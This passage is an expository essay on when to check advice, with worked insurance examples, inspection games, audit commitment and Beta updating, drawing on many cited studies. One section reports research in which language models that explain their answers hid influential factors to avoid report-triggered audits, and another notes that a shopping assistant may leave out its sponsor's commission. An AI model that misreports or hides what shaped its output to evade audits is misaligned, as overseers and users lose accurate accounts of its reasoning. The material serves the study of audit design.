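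That proviso can fail. A check has no value if no result would change her choice, however accurate or cheap it is. At *f* = 0.5 she would refuse without a check, so only a pass can change her mind. Suppose the check catches 10% of wrong recommendations. Of the recommendations that pass, 40% are wrong, and she would buy only if that share were below 37.5%. She would therefore refuse whatever the result, and should not take this check even if it is free. The check must catch more than 20% of wrong recommendations to be worth anything to her, and more than 43% to be worth 100.

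*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* describes a doctor deciding whether to test patients with HIV in Uganda for tuberculosis. If a patient is already very likely to have tuberculosis, the probability stays high enough to justify treatment even after a negative result, so the doctor should skip the test and treat at once. AI models sometimes make the mistake of buying tests that cannot affect what they do.

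An independent broker asked to check a policy might grade it as clearly suitable, doubtful or clearly unsuitable. A buyer with good reason to trust her adviser could treat "doubtful" as a pass, while one who suspects him should treat it as a fail. Mungan, in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, points out that the standard thresholds for testing assume a fixed pass mark. They therefore undervalue graded tests, and doctors who rely on them test too little. For the same reason, a buyer deciding whether to follow, check or refuse a recommendation should check in more cases than those thresholds suggest when the check returns a grade.

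### Advisers with mixed motives

So far *f* has come from rates in comparable trades. The buyer could also derive it from what the adviser earns and how much he cares about her. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, modeled how a listener should interpret advice from someone who cares partly about her and partly about himself. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, restate the model in three formulas. The first describes what the speaker wants:

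*R*<sub>Joint</sub>(*R*<sub>L</sub>, *R*<sub>S</sub>, λ, *a*) = λ*R*<sub>L</sub>(*a*) + (1 − λ)*R*<sub>S</sub>(*a*)

Here *a* is something the listener might do, such as buying the policy. It is worth *R*<sub>L</sub>(*a*) to the listener and *R*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) to the speaker. The weight λ measures the speaker's benevolence, from 0 if he considers only himself to 1 if he considers only the listener.

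In the worked example, an unsuitable purchase costs the buyer 1,000 and earns the adviser 200. If he gives her interests a weight of λ and his own a weight of 1 − λ, he values the sale at 200(1 − λ) − 1,000λ. This is positive only if λ is below one sixth, so an adviser who gave her interests more weight than that would not mislead her for 200. If the commission were 800, he would have to give her interests a weight of more than four ninths before he would not mislead her.

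The second formula gives the probability that the speaker makes a particular statement *u*:

*P*<sub>S</sub>(*u* | *R*<sub>S</sub>, *R*<sub>L</sub>, λ, *A*) ∝ exp{β<sub>S</sub> · Σ<sub>*a*∈*A*</sub> *R*<sub>Joint</sub>(*R*<sub>L</sub>, *R*<sub>S</sub>, λ, *a*) π<sub>L</sub>(*a* | *u*)}

*A* is the set of actions open to the listener, and π<sub>L</sub>(*a* | *u*) is the probability that a listener who takes words at face value does *a* after hearing *u*. The sum is the average joint reward the speaker expects from saying *u*. The exponential makes statements with higher rewards more likely, and the sign ∝ means the results still have to be scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. β<sub>S</sub> measures how consistently the speaker picks the statement that serves him best. He picks at random when it is zero and almost always picks the best one when it is high.

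With the third formula, the listener reasons backwards from the statement to her own reward:

*P*<sub>L</sub>(*R*<sub>L</sub> | *u*) ∝ *P*<sub>S</sub>(*u* | *R*<sub>S</sub>, *R*<sub>L</sub>, λ, *A*) *P*(*R*<sub>S</sub>) *P*(*R*<sub>L</sub>) *P*(λ)

This is Bayes' rule. For each value the action might have for her, she estimates how likely the speaker would have been to say *u*, then multiplies that probability by her prior beliefs about his reward, her own reward and his benevolence. If she is unsure of his reward or benevolence, she averages over the possibilities.

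The table applies the formulas to the insurance buyer, with β<sub>S</sub> at 0.01 and an adviser who can say only "buy" or "don't buy". The adviser expects the buyer to follow his advice, so the penalty for getting caught has no effect.

| Adviser's benevolence λ | Wrong share with a commission of 200 | Wrong share with a commission of 800 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 30% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 29% |
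| 0.75 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Whether the commission is 200 or 800, the buyer learns nothing from a purely selfish adviser's recommendation and can rely on a very benevolent adviser's. The size of the commission matters most between these extremes. At λ = 0.5, she should follow a recommendation that earns the adviser 200, because her expected loss is about 27 and a check costs 100. If it earns him 800, her expected loss is nearly 290, so she should pay for the check.

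A large commission weakens a recommendation because the commission could also explain why the adviser made it. Oktar and colleagues compare this to seeing water on a window and then noticing that the sprinkler is on, which makes rain a less likely explanation even if the sprinkler runs at random times. Psychologists call this effect "explaining away".

Their first experiment, with 77 people, supported the model's main predictions. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), by the same three researchers, reports two larger ones. In the first of these, 626 people judged recommendations of a credit card, a house or a prescription. The person recommending the credit card was a stranger, a neighbor, a close friend or a romantic partner, and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Average judgments correlated with the model's predictions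 at 0.94 to 0.99. However, a crude rule that subtracted the incentive from the adviser's benevolence explained just as much of the variation in individual answers, about 32%, so people could have produced these results without doing the full calculation or anything close to it.

The second experiment distinguished between the two explanations by linking the speaker's reward to the listener's. In the credit card case, for example, the speaker and listener would split the bonus. The 555 participants now trusted a recommendation more when the bonus was larger, which the model predicts but the subtraction rule does not.

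A buyer should be careful with that result, because a shared bonus can make a product more attractive without making the advice more honest. Suppose the insurance adviser gives the buyer 100 of his 200 commission and *f* stays at 0.5. An unsuitable policy now costs her 900 and a missed suitable one costs her 700. Following his recommendation costs 386 on average and refusing it costs 400, so she should now buy if she doesn't check, even though 43% of his recommendations are still wrong. The linked rewards in the medical version were more informative, because drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

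The buyer also has to estimate λ, which an adviser has an incentive to make look high. Wu and colleagues note that manipulators can get past people's vigilance by building a relationship or appealing to reciprocity. A friendly manner is weak evidence of benevolence if being friendly is part of the adviser's job.

### Choosing what to check

A buyer often can't check everything that matters. An insurance policy may have dozens of clauses, and she may have time to read only one properly. If the adviser wants the sale whatever the truth is, his talk alone doesn't help her. *Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) shows that he can still say something useful if she can check part of the product after listening to him.

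In one model, a product has several attributes, each either good or bad, and the more good ones it has, the more the buyer values it. The seller knows which are good and names the strongest few. The buyer checks one of those at random and buys only if it is good. The seller has no reason to name a weak attribute, because the buyer might check it and decide not to buy. He only has to claim that the attributes he names are better than the rest, not that they are good.

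Ball and Gao illustrate this with four attributes, where the product is worth 1 to the buyer for each good one and the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. Their formulas give these results:

| What the seller names | Chance of a sale | Buyer's average gain at a price of 1.5 | Highest price at which this works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she checks at random) | 50% | 0.75 | 3.00 |
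| The best attribute | 80% | 0.80 | 1.67 |
| The best two | 70% | 0.85 | 2.00 |
| The best three | 60% | 0.83 | 2.33 |

At a price of 1.5, the buyer wants any product with at least two good attributes. If exactly two are good, she rejects the product half the time when she checks at random, but always buys it when the seller names the best two. The seller's guidance also leads her to buy more products with only one good attribute, but this hurts her less than buying more products with two helps her, so both sides gain.

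The arrangement breaks down at higher prices because the buyer starts to prefer a stricter test, which is to check an attribute the seller did not name. If that attribute is good, all the ones he named must be good too. At the highest price for each arrangement, she gains only as much as she would from checking at random, and the seller takes the whole benefit. A seller who could set the price would do best in this example by charging 3 and naming nothing, which leaves her with no gain. The advice is therefore more likely to help her when the adviser does not control the price, as is often true of someone working on commission.

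If the adviser points to the product's best attribute, a buyer who checks it must interpret the result differently from that of a random check. The product is worth 3 on average if a random attribute is good, but only 2.5 if the best one is, because even a poor product may have one strong point. A bad result is much more informative, since it means that all the other attributes are bad too.

Any partial check is limited in how well it can separate good products from bad ones. A seller whose product has three good attributes can make the same claims as a seller whose product has four, and the buyer will notice only if she happens to check the missing one. Ball and Gao use this to show that, in any equilibrium, the first seller's chance of a sale is at least three quarters of the second's.

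The same kind of arrangement exists when the buyer can check several attributes, but not when she can check them all, because then she doesn't need the adviser's guidance. Ball and Gao also assume that checks are free up to a fixed number and impossible beyond it, and that all attributes matter equally. A buyer with one crucial requirement should check that first, even if the adviser names a different attribute.

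### Who should choose the evidence

In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) tested whether the buyer should decide what to verify. They had 540 students in Nottingham play games based on models by Glazer and Rubinstein. In each of thirty rounds, an adviser saw two cards with values from 1 to 9. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. He told the decision-maker what both cards were, truthfully or not, and she accepted or rejected the hand. He earned a point whenever she accepted. She earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one, so her average payoff is also the share of decisions she got right.

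In one version she had only his word. In another she chose one card to see before deciding, and in a third he chose which card to show her. The decision-makers' average payoffs were:

| Evidence | Good hand means 11 or more | Good hand means 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Decision-maker chooses a card | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adviser chooses a card | 0.77 | 0.83 |

Without evidence, decision-makers did slightly worse than if they had ignored the adviser and always made the same choice, which would have earned 0.56 and 0.66. They did much better when they saw one card. In both sessions, they did slightly better when they chose the card themselves, but the difference was not statistically significant.

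In the sessions with a threshold of 11, advisers who claimed a good hand showed their higher card 96% of the time. They almost never lied about that card, so the decision-maker had to judge whether it was high enough. Decision-makers who chose which card to see acted more like auditors. They looked at the higher claim only 65% of the time and caught a false claim in 30% of cases. When they caught one, they nearly always rejected the hand, which was the right choice because only about one such hand in ten was good. When they found no lie, they were too trusting and often accepted hands after seeing a low card.

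Decision-makers would have done better with a simple rule. Those who chose which card to check should have checked the one with the higher claim, and accepted only if the adviser claimed a good hand, the card matched his claim and its value was at least 7. This rule would have earned 0.848 against the advisers' actual behavior, compared with 0.853 for the best possible strategy and 0.792 for checking a card at random and accepting whenever the adviser claimed a good hand and the card matched his claim. A truthful claim about one card is weak evidence of a good hand, because advisers with a bad hand and one high card usually told the truth about the high card and inflated the low one.

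Advisers with bad hands also tended to claim no more than they needed. When the decision-maker could choose a card, advisers reported 42% of bad hands as exactly 11, compared with 22% when there was no evidence. A decision-maker who picked cards at random could have raised her payoff from 0.792 to 0.820 by rejecting any claim below 12.

These results apply only to the choice of what to check, because every decision-maker in the two evidence games saw one card for free and didn't have to decide whether to check at all. The two possible mistakes in the games were also equally bad. The insurance buyer loses more from a bad purchase than from missing a good one, so she should demand stronger evidence before she buys.

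### Where the rule goes wrong

The buyer will usually have to guess *f*. For a single decision, she can use her average estimate. If she thinks the adviser is equally likely to be completely honest or to recommend the policy to everyone, she can set *f* at 0.5 and use the same formula. Guessing too low can cost her more than guessing too high. Suppose a check costs 100. If she guesses 0.05 and the true rate is 0.5, she will follow the advice and lose 329 more than she needed to. If she guesses 0.5 and the true rate is 0.05, she will pay for a check she did not need, which leaves her only 30 worse off. She should therefore check when a check is cheap and her estimate is uncertain. The rate may also change once the adviser expects her to check.

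The buyer's figures for her losses are also guesses. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have no agreed method for setting the probability at which to treat, and that the right figure varies with the patient's condition and with how each person weighs the risks. A buyer can still test whether a different guess would change her choice. At *f* = 0.5, paying 100 to check is still the best choice even if she has overestimated both losses by a factor of three.

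People also tend to count the fee for a check and forget the delay. Suppose the check takes a month and the 600 she loses by going without a suitable policy builds up evenly over a year. If the policy suits her, the delay costs her 50. At *f* = 0.1, following costs 130. Without the delay, the check costs 100, so she would check. With the delay included, it costs 143, so she should follow the recommendation.

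The most expensive mistake is to rely on a check that the adviser controls. Suppose the adviser refers the buyer to a reviewer who charges 100 and approves everything, but she believes that the reviewer catches 80% of errors. At *f* = 0.5 she expects a total cost of 186. Because the reviewer approves everything, she buys every time, and her true expected cost is 529, compared with 343 for refusing. Asking a shopping assistant to double-check its own recommendation has a similar weakness, because an instruction that biased the first answer can bias the second. In the card game, the evidence stayed useful even though advisers chose it, because they could not alter the card. A buyer can likewise let her adviser choose which document to show her if he cannot alter it and she assumes that it is the best one he has.

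## Setting an audit rate when the adviser expects audits

The rule for a single recommendation treats the false-recommendation rate as fixed. But an adviser who sees many clients learns how often they check, and if he cares about money, he will adjust how often he makes false recommendations. If the buyer in the worked example always follows his advice, the adviser will recommend the premium policy to everyone, and following will cost her 600 on average.

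If she always checks instead, every false recommendation costs him 300, so he stops making them. Each check then costs her 100 and only confirms what he told her, so she would save money by following his advice without checking. Once she does that, he can profit from misleading her again.

Neither habit lasts, because each gives the other side a reason to change. In the stable outcome, she checks some recommendations at random, and he unpredictably misleads some of the clients he could mislead. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s, and people have since applied it to tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

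### Finding the two rates

Let *a* be the audit rate. When the policy does not suit a client, the adviser gets nothing by admitting it. If he recommends it anyway, he earns 200 when she doesn't check and loses 300 when she does. He has no preference between lying and honesty when

200(1 − *a*) − 300*a* = 0, which gives *a* = 200/500 = 0.4.

In general, the threshold audit rate is the commission divided by the sum of the commission and the penalty. The adviser lies to every client he can if audits are less frequent than this, and never lies if they are more frequent.

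The buyer has no preference between following and checking when the expected loss from a wrong recommendation equals the price of a check. That happens when *w* × 1,000 = 100, so the wrong share *w* is 10%. The policy suits 40 clients in a hundred, so the false-recommendation rate is

*f* = (0.4/0.6) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.074.

He therefore misleads 7.4% of the sixty clients whom the policy does not suit, or between four and five of them. When she audits 40% of his recommendations and he misleads at this rate, neither can gain by doing anything else, which game theorists call an *equilibrium*. Refusing would cost her 540, so she has no reason to do it.

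At these rates, a recommendation costs the buyer 100 on average. She checks forty of every hundred recommendations, which costs her 4,000. Ten of the hundred are false and she misses six of them, which costs her another 6,000.

This rate of lying is much lower than most rates in the experiments on human advisers, such as the 26% for physicians in the Copenhagen baseline. A buyer who thinks her adviser lies about that often, and won't change in response to audits, should check every time. The equilibrium applies to an adviser who watches his clients and responds to the risk of an audit.

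### What makes the adviser more honest

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs, so some obvious remedies don't work. The table changes one number in the example at a time.

| Change to the example | Audit rate | False-recommendation rate | Buyer's average cost per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 7.4% | 100 |
| Penalty rises from 300 to 600 | 25% | 7.4% | 100 |
| Commission rises from 200 to 800 | 73% | 7.4% | 100 |
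| Check cost falls from 100 to 50 | 40% | 3.5% | 50 |
| Check catches only 80% of lies | 50% | 9.5% | 125 |

Doubling the penalty leaves the adviser as honest as before. He would lie less at first, but then checks would no longer be worth their price to the buyer, and she would audit less until lying became profitable again. She ends up auditing 25% of recommendations instead of 40%. Her average cost stays at 100 because she spends less on checks but makes more bad purchases. A cheaper check halves the share of wrong recommendations she will tolerate, so the false-recommendation rate falls from 7.4% to 3.5%. She still audits 40% of recommendations, since the adviser's payoffs have not changed.

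*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) offers the same reasoning as an explanation for the many field studies in which harsher punishment did not reduce crime. Most accounts of deterrence consider only the offender's incentives and overlook the inspector's.

A larger penalty does make the adviser more honest if the buyer receives it. If she collected the 300, a check would be worth 1,300 to her whenever the recommendation was false, so she would be willing to check once the wrong share reached 7.7%. The false-recommendation rate would fall to 5.6%, or to 4.4% with a penalty of 600. Paying the adviser a bonus of 50 each time a check proved him right would instead make checking more expensive and raise the false-recommendation rate to 11%.

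Without a penalty, the formula gives an audit rate of 200/200, or 1, so the buyer has to check everything. An adviser who loses only the sale when caught lying is no worse off than if he had been honest, so any chance of getting away with a lie makes it worthwhile. A developer who earns commission through Shopify is close to this position, since a returned order costs the developer only the commission. Where no formal penalty exists, the risk of losing future business may act as one.

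If the check is imperfect, the buyer has to audit more often. With a check that catches 80% of lies, the buyer must audit half of the recommendations to give each lie a 40% chance of exposure. A check that catches fewer than 40% of lies can't deter this adviser even if the buyer uses it every time.

### Announcing the rate in advance

The buyer can do much better if she commits to an audit rate before the adviser speaks and he believes her. If she audits slightly more than 40% of his recommendations, lying loses him money on average, so he stops. She makes no bad purchases and pays only for the checks, which cost her about 40 per recommendation instead of 100. Averaged over all clients, including those he now advises against the premium policy, her cost falls from 44 to 16.

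von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this result for a whole class of such games and credits the idea to Maschler, who published it in 1966. The inspector commits to the same rate that she would have used in the ordinary equilibrium, the other party responds by obeying the rules, and the inspector gains. The other party's payoff doesn't change. The insurance adviser, too, earns 80 per client on average with or without the announcement, because his lies earned him nothing on average in the equilibrium. Avenhaus and colleagues call this *inspector leadership*. Only the inspector can lead in this way, as von Stengel points out, because someone with a duty to obey can hardly announce that he will break the rules a certain share of the time.

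A larger penalty helps the buyer if she can commit to an audit rate. Raising the penalty to 600 cuts the required audit rate to 25% and her cost to about 25 per recommendation. Whoever sets the penalties in a market should therefore check whether buyers can commit to audits, because a heavier fine that buyers don't receive doesn't help them if they can't commit.

The announced rate should leave a margin for error. Each lie loses the adviser 5 on average at a 41% audit rate but gains him 5 at 39%, so at 39% an adviser who cared only about money would mislead everyone. A buyer who audited 39% of his recommendations and followed the rest would lose 405 per recommendation. Announcing 50% costs her only 10 more than announcing 40%, so if she is unsure of his commission or the penalty, she should choose a rate that is clearly higher than necessary.

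The buyer's promise to check at random is hard to keep once the adviser believes it. All his recommendations are then right, so every check costs her 100 and finds nothing wrong. Whenever her random draw selects a recommendation to check, she would rather skip the check. The adviser can work this out. If he expects her to skip checks, lying becomes profitable again, and they return to the equilibrium in which each recommendation costs her 100.

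She therefore needs something that stops her from changing her mind. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" or another randomizing device whose probabilities the other side can verify. She could also pay an independent reviewer in advance for a fixed share of cases and let the reviewer draw them, since she would then save nothing by skipping a check. An insurer or employer that receives thousands of recommendations can publish its audit figures, but a person buying one policy can't.

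A fixed stock of audits creates another problem if the adviser can count them. Suppose the premium policy does not suit either of his next two clients, and his firm can make only one check and will dismiss him if it catches him lying. If the firm checks the first client, he can safely mislead the second. Otherwise it will check the second, and he will have to be honest with that client. If the firm checks the first client with probability *a*, honesty with that client is worth 200*a* to him, because he can deceive the second if the check has been used. Lying to the first client is worth 200(1 − *a*) − 300*a*. The two are equal at *a* = 2/7, or about 29%.

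This is less than 40% because an unused check still protects the second client, and because an adviser caught with the first client loses his chance with the second. In von Stengel's longer versions of the game, where the inspector commits to her schedule, the other party obeys the rules while any inspections remain and breaks them at every opportunity once they run out. A buyer with a limited budget should hide how much is left or use a separate random draw to decide whether to check each recommendation.

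Economists also study checks that both sides agree to in advance. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets With Costly State Verification*, considered people whose wealth varies at random and who want to insure one another. Only the owner knows how much he has unless someone pays to verify it, and a contract has to specify when that will happen. The usual illustration of *costly state verification* is a loan in which the lender audits the borrower only if he says he can't repay in full. Similarly, the insurance buyer checks recommendations of the premium policy and accepts advice to take the basic one. Both the lender and the buyer check the claim that the speaker would gain from making falsely.

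### When exposure is the only penalty

The 300 penalty in the worked example comes from outside the conversation. In some models, being caught is itself the penalty, because a listener who catches a lie thinks worse of the speaker's case. *Cheap talk and Lie detection* (Sadakane and Tam, 2022) starts from Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model but gives the speaker a simpler aim, which is to get the listener to choose as high a number as possible, whatever the truth is. The listener wants her number to match the truth, and she can pay to learn whether his claim is true.

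When every true value is equally likely, the equilibrium that is best for the listener divides speakers into three groups:

- Those with high true values state them precisely and truthfully.
- Those with low values lie by copying one of these high claims, so the listener checks high claims at random.
- Those in the middle make a vague but true statement, which she never checks.

Suppose the number is how much insurance cover a client needs. An adviser whose client needs a middling amount could claim that she needs a lot. But if she checked and found that he was lying, she would take him for an adviser whose client needs little, and buy very little. He does better with a vague claim that she accepts without checking. She has good reason to accept it, because the middling amounts are too close together for a check to be worthwhile. Under these conditions, she should reserve her checks for precise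 claims that she needs a lot of cover.

This argument depends on a check that reveals only whether the claim was false. Sadakane and Tam compare it with a check that costs the same and reveals the true value, and find that the more informative check is worse for the listener. If she checks a false claim of high need and learns the truth, she buys the middling amount, which is what the adviser could have expected from honesty. He therefore loses nothing by lying. The same is true in the worked example when the penalty is zero. With the 300 penalty, a check that reveals the truth does deter him, so a buyer has reason to choose the less informative check only if her adviser faces no penalty beyond being exposed.

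Sadakane and Tam also find that in the best equilibrium, the information the listener gets from checking is worth exactly what it costs her. She benefits only because the threat of checking prevents lies. In the insurance example, if the buyer secretly stopped checking while the adviser continued to mislead 7.4% of the clients he could, following would cost her 100 per recommendation, the same as before. But if she had no way to check, he would mislead every client he could.

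The threat of an audit works only if checking is cheap enough and the buyer is doubtful enough. If the premium policy suited 95% of clients, even an adviser who recommended it to everyone would be wrong only 5% of the time. Following his advice would cost the buyer 50 on average, so she would never pay 100 to check, and he would have no reason to stop recommending it to everyone. In the original example, she would also never check if a check cost more than 375, the most that a perfect check can be worth to her.

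Shaver (2025), in *Cheap Talk with Costly Verification*, changes one assumption, so that the listener knows what a check will cost her but the speaker does not. This answers the objection to the inspection game that few buyers decide whether to check by tossing a coin. Buyers don't need to randomize as long as the adviser can't tell which of them will check.

Suppose that check costs in the insurance example vary evenly between 0 and 200 across buyers. The adviser is indifferent when 40% of buyers check, namely those whose cost is below 80. A buyer whose cost is exactly 80 is indifferent at a wrong share of 8%, which corresponds to a false-recommendation rate of 5.8%. Each buyer makes a definite choice, but the audits look random to the adviser. Checks now also bring a net gain, because following costs 80 at this wrong share, while those who check pay only 40 on average. In Shaver's model,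 too, the value of the information exceeds the expected cost of checking.

In that model, a speaker tells the truth if his true value is above a threshold and otherwise lies by claiming the value of someone above it. As checking becomes almost effortless, the listener checks almost every claim, but speakers with the lowest values still lie. If they stopped, she would have no reason to check, and then they could lie safely. Easier fact-checking can therefore make lies rarer or easier to expose without ending them.

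### What people do in inspection experiments

In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) had 178 people in Nottingham play employers and employees. Each pair stayed together for at least 70 rounds. An employee earned 20 points for working, 35 for shirking if the employer did not inspect and 15 for shirking if the employer did. If the employee worked, the employer earned 45 without inspecting and 30 if she paid to inspect. If the employee shirked, the employer earned 5 without inspecting and 10 if she inspected. In the one-shot equilibrium, employers inspect 75% of the time and employees shirk 75% of the time.

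In the basic version of the game, employers inspected in 70% of rounds, close to the theory's prediction, but employees shirked in only 46%, much less often than predicted. At a 70% inspection rate, shirking earned 21 points on average and working earned 20, so employees gave up very little by working more often.

The employers gave up more. An employer would have earned 26.6 points per round without inspecting and 20.8 by inspecting, against an employee who shirked 46% of the time. On these averages, the employers inspected too often, although an inspection in one round may have discouraged shirking in later ones.

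In other versions, employers could also spend up to 5 points on a sanction or a reward, which took three times as much from the employee or gave him three times as much. Some employers could use these only after an inspection, and others could use them at any time:

| Version | Employers inspected | Employees shirked |
|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 70% | 46% |
| Sanctions, only after an inspection | 56% | 29% |
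| Rewards, only after an inspection | 76% | 29% |
| Sanctions at any time | 55% | 29% |
| Rewards at any time | 32% | 15% |

A selfish employer in a single round would never pay for a sanction or a reward, so the simple theory predicts that neither will affect shirking. Both reduced it, however, and rewards worked best when employers didn't have to inspect first. Those employers learned from their own earnings whether the employee had worked. An insurance buyer can't copy them because she doesn't know whether her adviser was honest until she checks. Her case is closer to the two versions that required an inspection first. In those versions, sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally, but employers who could impose sanctions inspected less and kept all the gains for themselves.

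An earlier experiment by the same team, *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Standard theory predicts that fines deter violations and bonuses encourage violations. These predictions make sense if the authority collects the fines and pays the bonuses, because fines then make inspections more attractive to the authority and bonuses make them more expensive. In the experiment, fines deterred violations, as predicted.

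Real people may also respond to a heavier penalty even when the inspector does not receive it. In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction that tougher punishment reduces inspections and leaves crime unchanged. They concluded that it does deter crime. An offender who reacts to the size of the fine, without working out that inspectors will relax, commits fewer offenses. The zero effect in the insurance example is therefore a prediction about advisers who calculate carefully. A sales company that tracks how often customers check is more likely to do so than a single agent.

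### Checking after the decision

A check does not deter anyone if it has no consequences. *Sender-Receiver Games with Endogenous Ex-Post Information Acquisition* (Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles, 2019) reports an experiment with 162 pairs of participants at the University of East Anglia, each made up of a sender and a receiver. One option paid each person £10, and the other paid the sender £14 and the receiver £6. Only the sender knew these amounts, and he told the receiver which option would earn her more. After choosing, some receivers could find out whether the sender had lied, and could then send him a message.

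When the information was free, 93% of receivers looked at it, and 23% paid to see it when it cost £1, even though it could no longer affect their earnings. Some may have been curious, and others may have wanted to thank or scold the sender; one receiver wrote "enjoy the money" in a message.

| What the receiver could learn after choosing | Senders who lied | Receivers who followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
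| Nothing about the sender's honesty | 26% | 88% |
| The truth, automatically | 23% | 87% |
| The truth, for £1 | 33% | 87% |
| The truth, for free | 24% | 80% |

The differences in lying were not statistically significant. With about forty pairs in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Poulsen and Zevallos-Porles also cite earlier work by Greenberg and colleagues in which senders lied less when they knew the receiver would learn the truth. Still, the inspection game predicts this result, since the check came too late to stop the sale and a dishonest sender risked no fine, only an angry message.

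Many checks on real advice work this way. A buyer who reads reviews of her policy a month after she signed may learn that she was misled, but her adviser has already earned his 200. Her discovery deters him only if she can cancel the sale, report him or warn other clients.

### Audits that depend on what the adviser reports

The insurance buyer checks only when the adviser recommends the premium policy, so the adviser's recommendation determines whether he faces an audit. This causes no trouble in the example, because the adviser can avoid an audit only by giving up the commission. In other settings, an adviser can avoid audits by leaving information out of his advice.

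*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in language models that explain their own answers. A model answers a question and then gives each part of the input, or *factor*, a score between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced the answer. In a question about hiring, the factors might be the candidates' identities, their punctuality and the job requirements. An auditor tests a factor by changing it several times and recording how often the answer changes. Each test costs money, so the auditor can test only some of the factors.

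It seems sensible to test the factors that the model describes as most important. But every test is slightly noisy, so even a truthful report loses some points when the auditor checks it. If *p* is the reported score, Δ the true influence and *n* the number of changes that the auditor tries, the expected loss from one factor is

(chance of an audit) × [(*p* − Δ)² + Δ(1 − Δ)/*n*].

The first term in the brackets penalizes an inaccurate report. The second is noise, which the model can't reduce by being truthful. Suppose changing a factor alters the answer half the time, and the auditor tries three changes. A truthful report of 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.083 if the auditor tests it. If the chance of an audit rises with the reported score, a report of 0 avoids the test and has no loss, so the model does better by denying that the factor mattered.

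If the auditor chooses factors without regard to the report, reporting a false 0 no longer protects the adviser. When the auditor tests that factor, the expected loss is 0.333 for the false report and 0.083 for the truthful one. The noise adds the same amount to the expected loss either way, so only accuracy affects which report is better. Audits chosen independently of the report therefore lead the adviser to report truthfully, as long as every factor has some chance of being tested.

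Zhang and colleagues used measurements from 4,000 cases to calculate the best report for a simulated agent whose only goal was to maximize its score. When audits followed the report, the agent gave a score of zero to 36.9% of the factors and reported the rest truthfully. When audits were independent of the report, all its reports were truthful. A mixed rule did almost as well without additional audits. When the auditor assigned 10% of the budget independently and the rest according to the report, about 98% of the reports were truthful.

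A bonus for reporting factors did not solve the problem. It led the agent to report factors as influential when they were not, with scores of around 0.39.

Real models followed the incentives less closely than the simulated agent did. Zhang and colleagues gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a choice of possible reports. When told the expected payoff of each report, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide the factors under report-based audits and to tell the truth under independent ones. When told only the audit rule, they adapted much less. Over repeated rounds with feedback, they moved partway toward the predicted behavior. A company that trained a model on its audit scores could teach it to respond to audits in the same way without explaining the payoffs.

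A buyer may ask a shopping assistant what influenced its recommendation and test only the reasons it gives. If the assistant leaves out the sponsor's commission, she never tests whether the commission mattered. She should reserve some tests for influences the assistant did not mention, for example by repeating the request with the sponsorship removed, if she can.

Noisy audits can also stop an honest human adviser from giving good advice. Suppose that the penalty in the insurance example is 3,000, the buyer checks every recommendation, and the check wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. Recommending a suitable premium policy then earns the adviser 200 nine times out of ten and costs him 3,000 the tenth time, an average loss of 120. He would do better to recommend the basic policy to everyone, so the buyer could no longer trust advice that seems to go against the adviser's interest. With a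 penalty that large, a perfect check would deter lies at an audit rate of just over 6%. At that rate, recommending a suitable premium policy would leave him about 180 better off on average, even with the faulty check.

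## Using a reputation record

When the buyer checks a recommendation, she learns about the adviser as well as the policy. Once she or other clients have checked several of his recommendations, she can use his own record, rather than the rate from a similar trade, to estimate how often his advice is wrong.

### From a record to a wrong share

Suppose she starts with no idea how often his recommendations of the premium policy are wrong, so she treats every wrong share between 0 and 100% as equally likely. Statisticians call this starting point a *uniform prior*. If *n* checks then find *k* wrong recommendations, her expected wrong share is

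(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This estimate is the average of a *Beta distribution*, a curve that shows how likely each value of an unknown proportion is. Revising an estimate this way is called *Beta updating*. It gives the same answer as adding two imaginary checks to the record, one that found a good recommendation and one that found a bad one.

Before any checks, she estimates a 50% chance that a recommendation is wrong. After nine clean checks the estimate is 1/11, or 9.1%. This is just below 10%, the point at which following the advice costs as much as a check priced at 100, so she can follow the next recommendation unchecked. If one check found a wrong recommendation, she needs nineteen checks in all to bring the estimate below 10% (2/21 is 9.5%), and each further wrong recommendation adds ten. If a check costs 300, two clean checks are enough, and if it costs 50, she needs nineteen.

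The uniform prior allows for wrong shares above 60%, which can't occur in the worked example, but this makes almost no difference after nine clean checks. A firmer starting belief matters more. Suppose the buyer begins with the 28% wrong share implied by the baseline market in Copenhagen, and holds that belief as strongly as if she had already seen ten checks, 2.8 of them bad. After *n* clean checks her estimate is 2.8/(10 + *n*), so she needs nineteen to get below 10%. She needs more clean checks than the buyer with the uniform prior, even though she starts out less suspicious.

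A buyer who expects more advice from the same adviser has another reason to check, because she learns nothing about him from recommendations she follows unchecked. After nine clean checks, checking the tenth recommendation costs her 9 more than following it. But she has a 9.1% chance of catching a lie, which would raise her estimate of that risk to 16.7% and lead her to keep checking. That possibility is worth about 6 to her on each later recommendation, so she should check the tenth if she expects at least two more.

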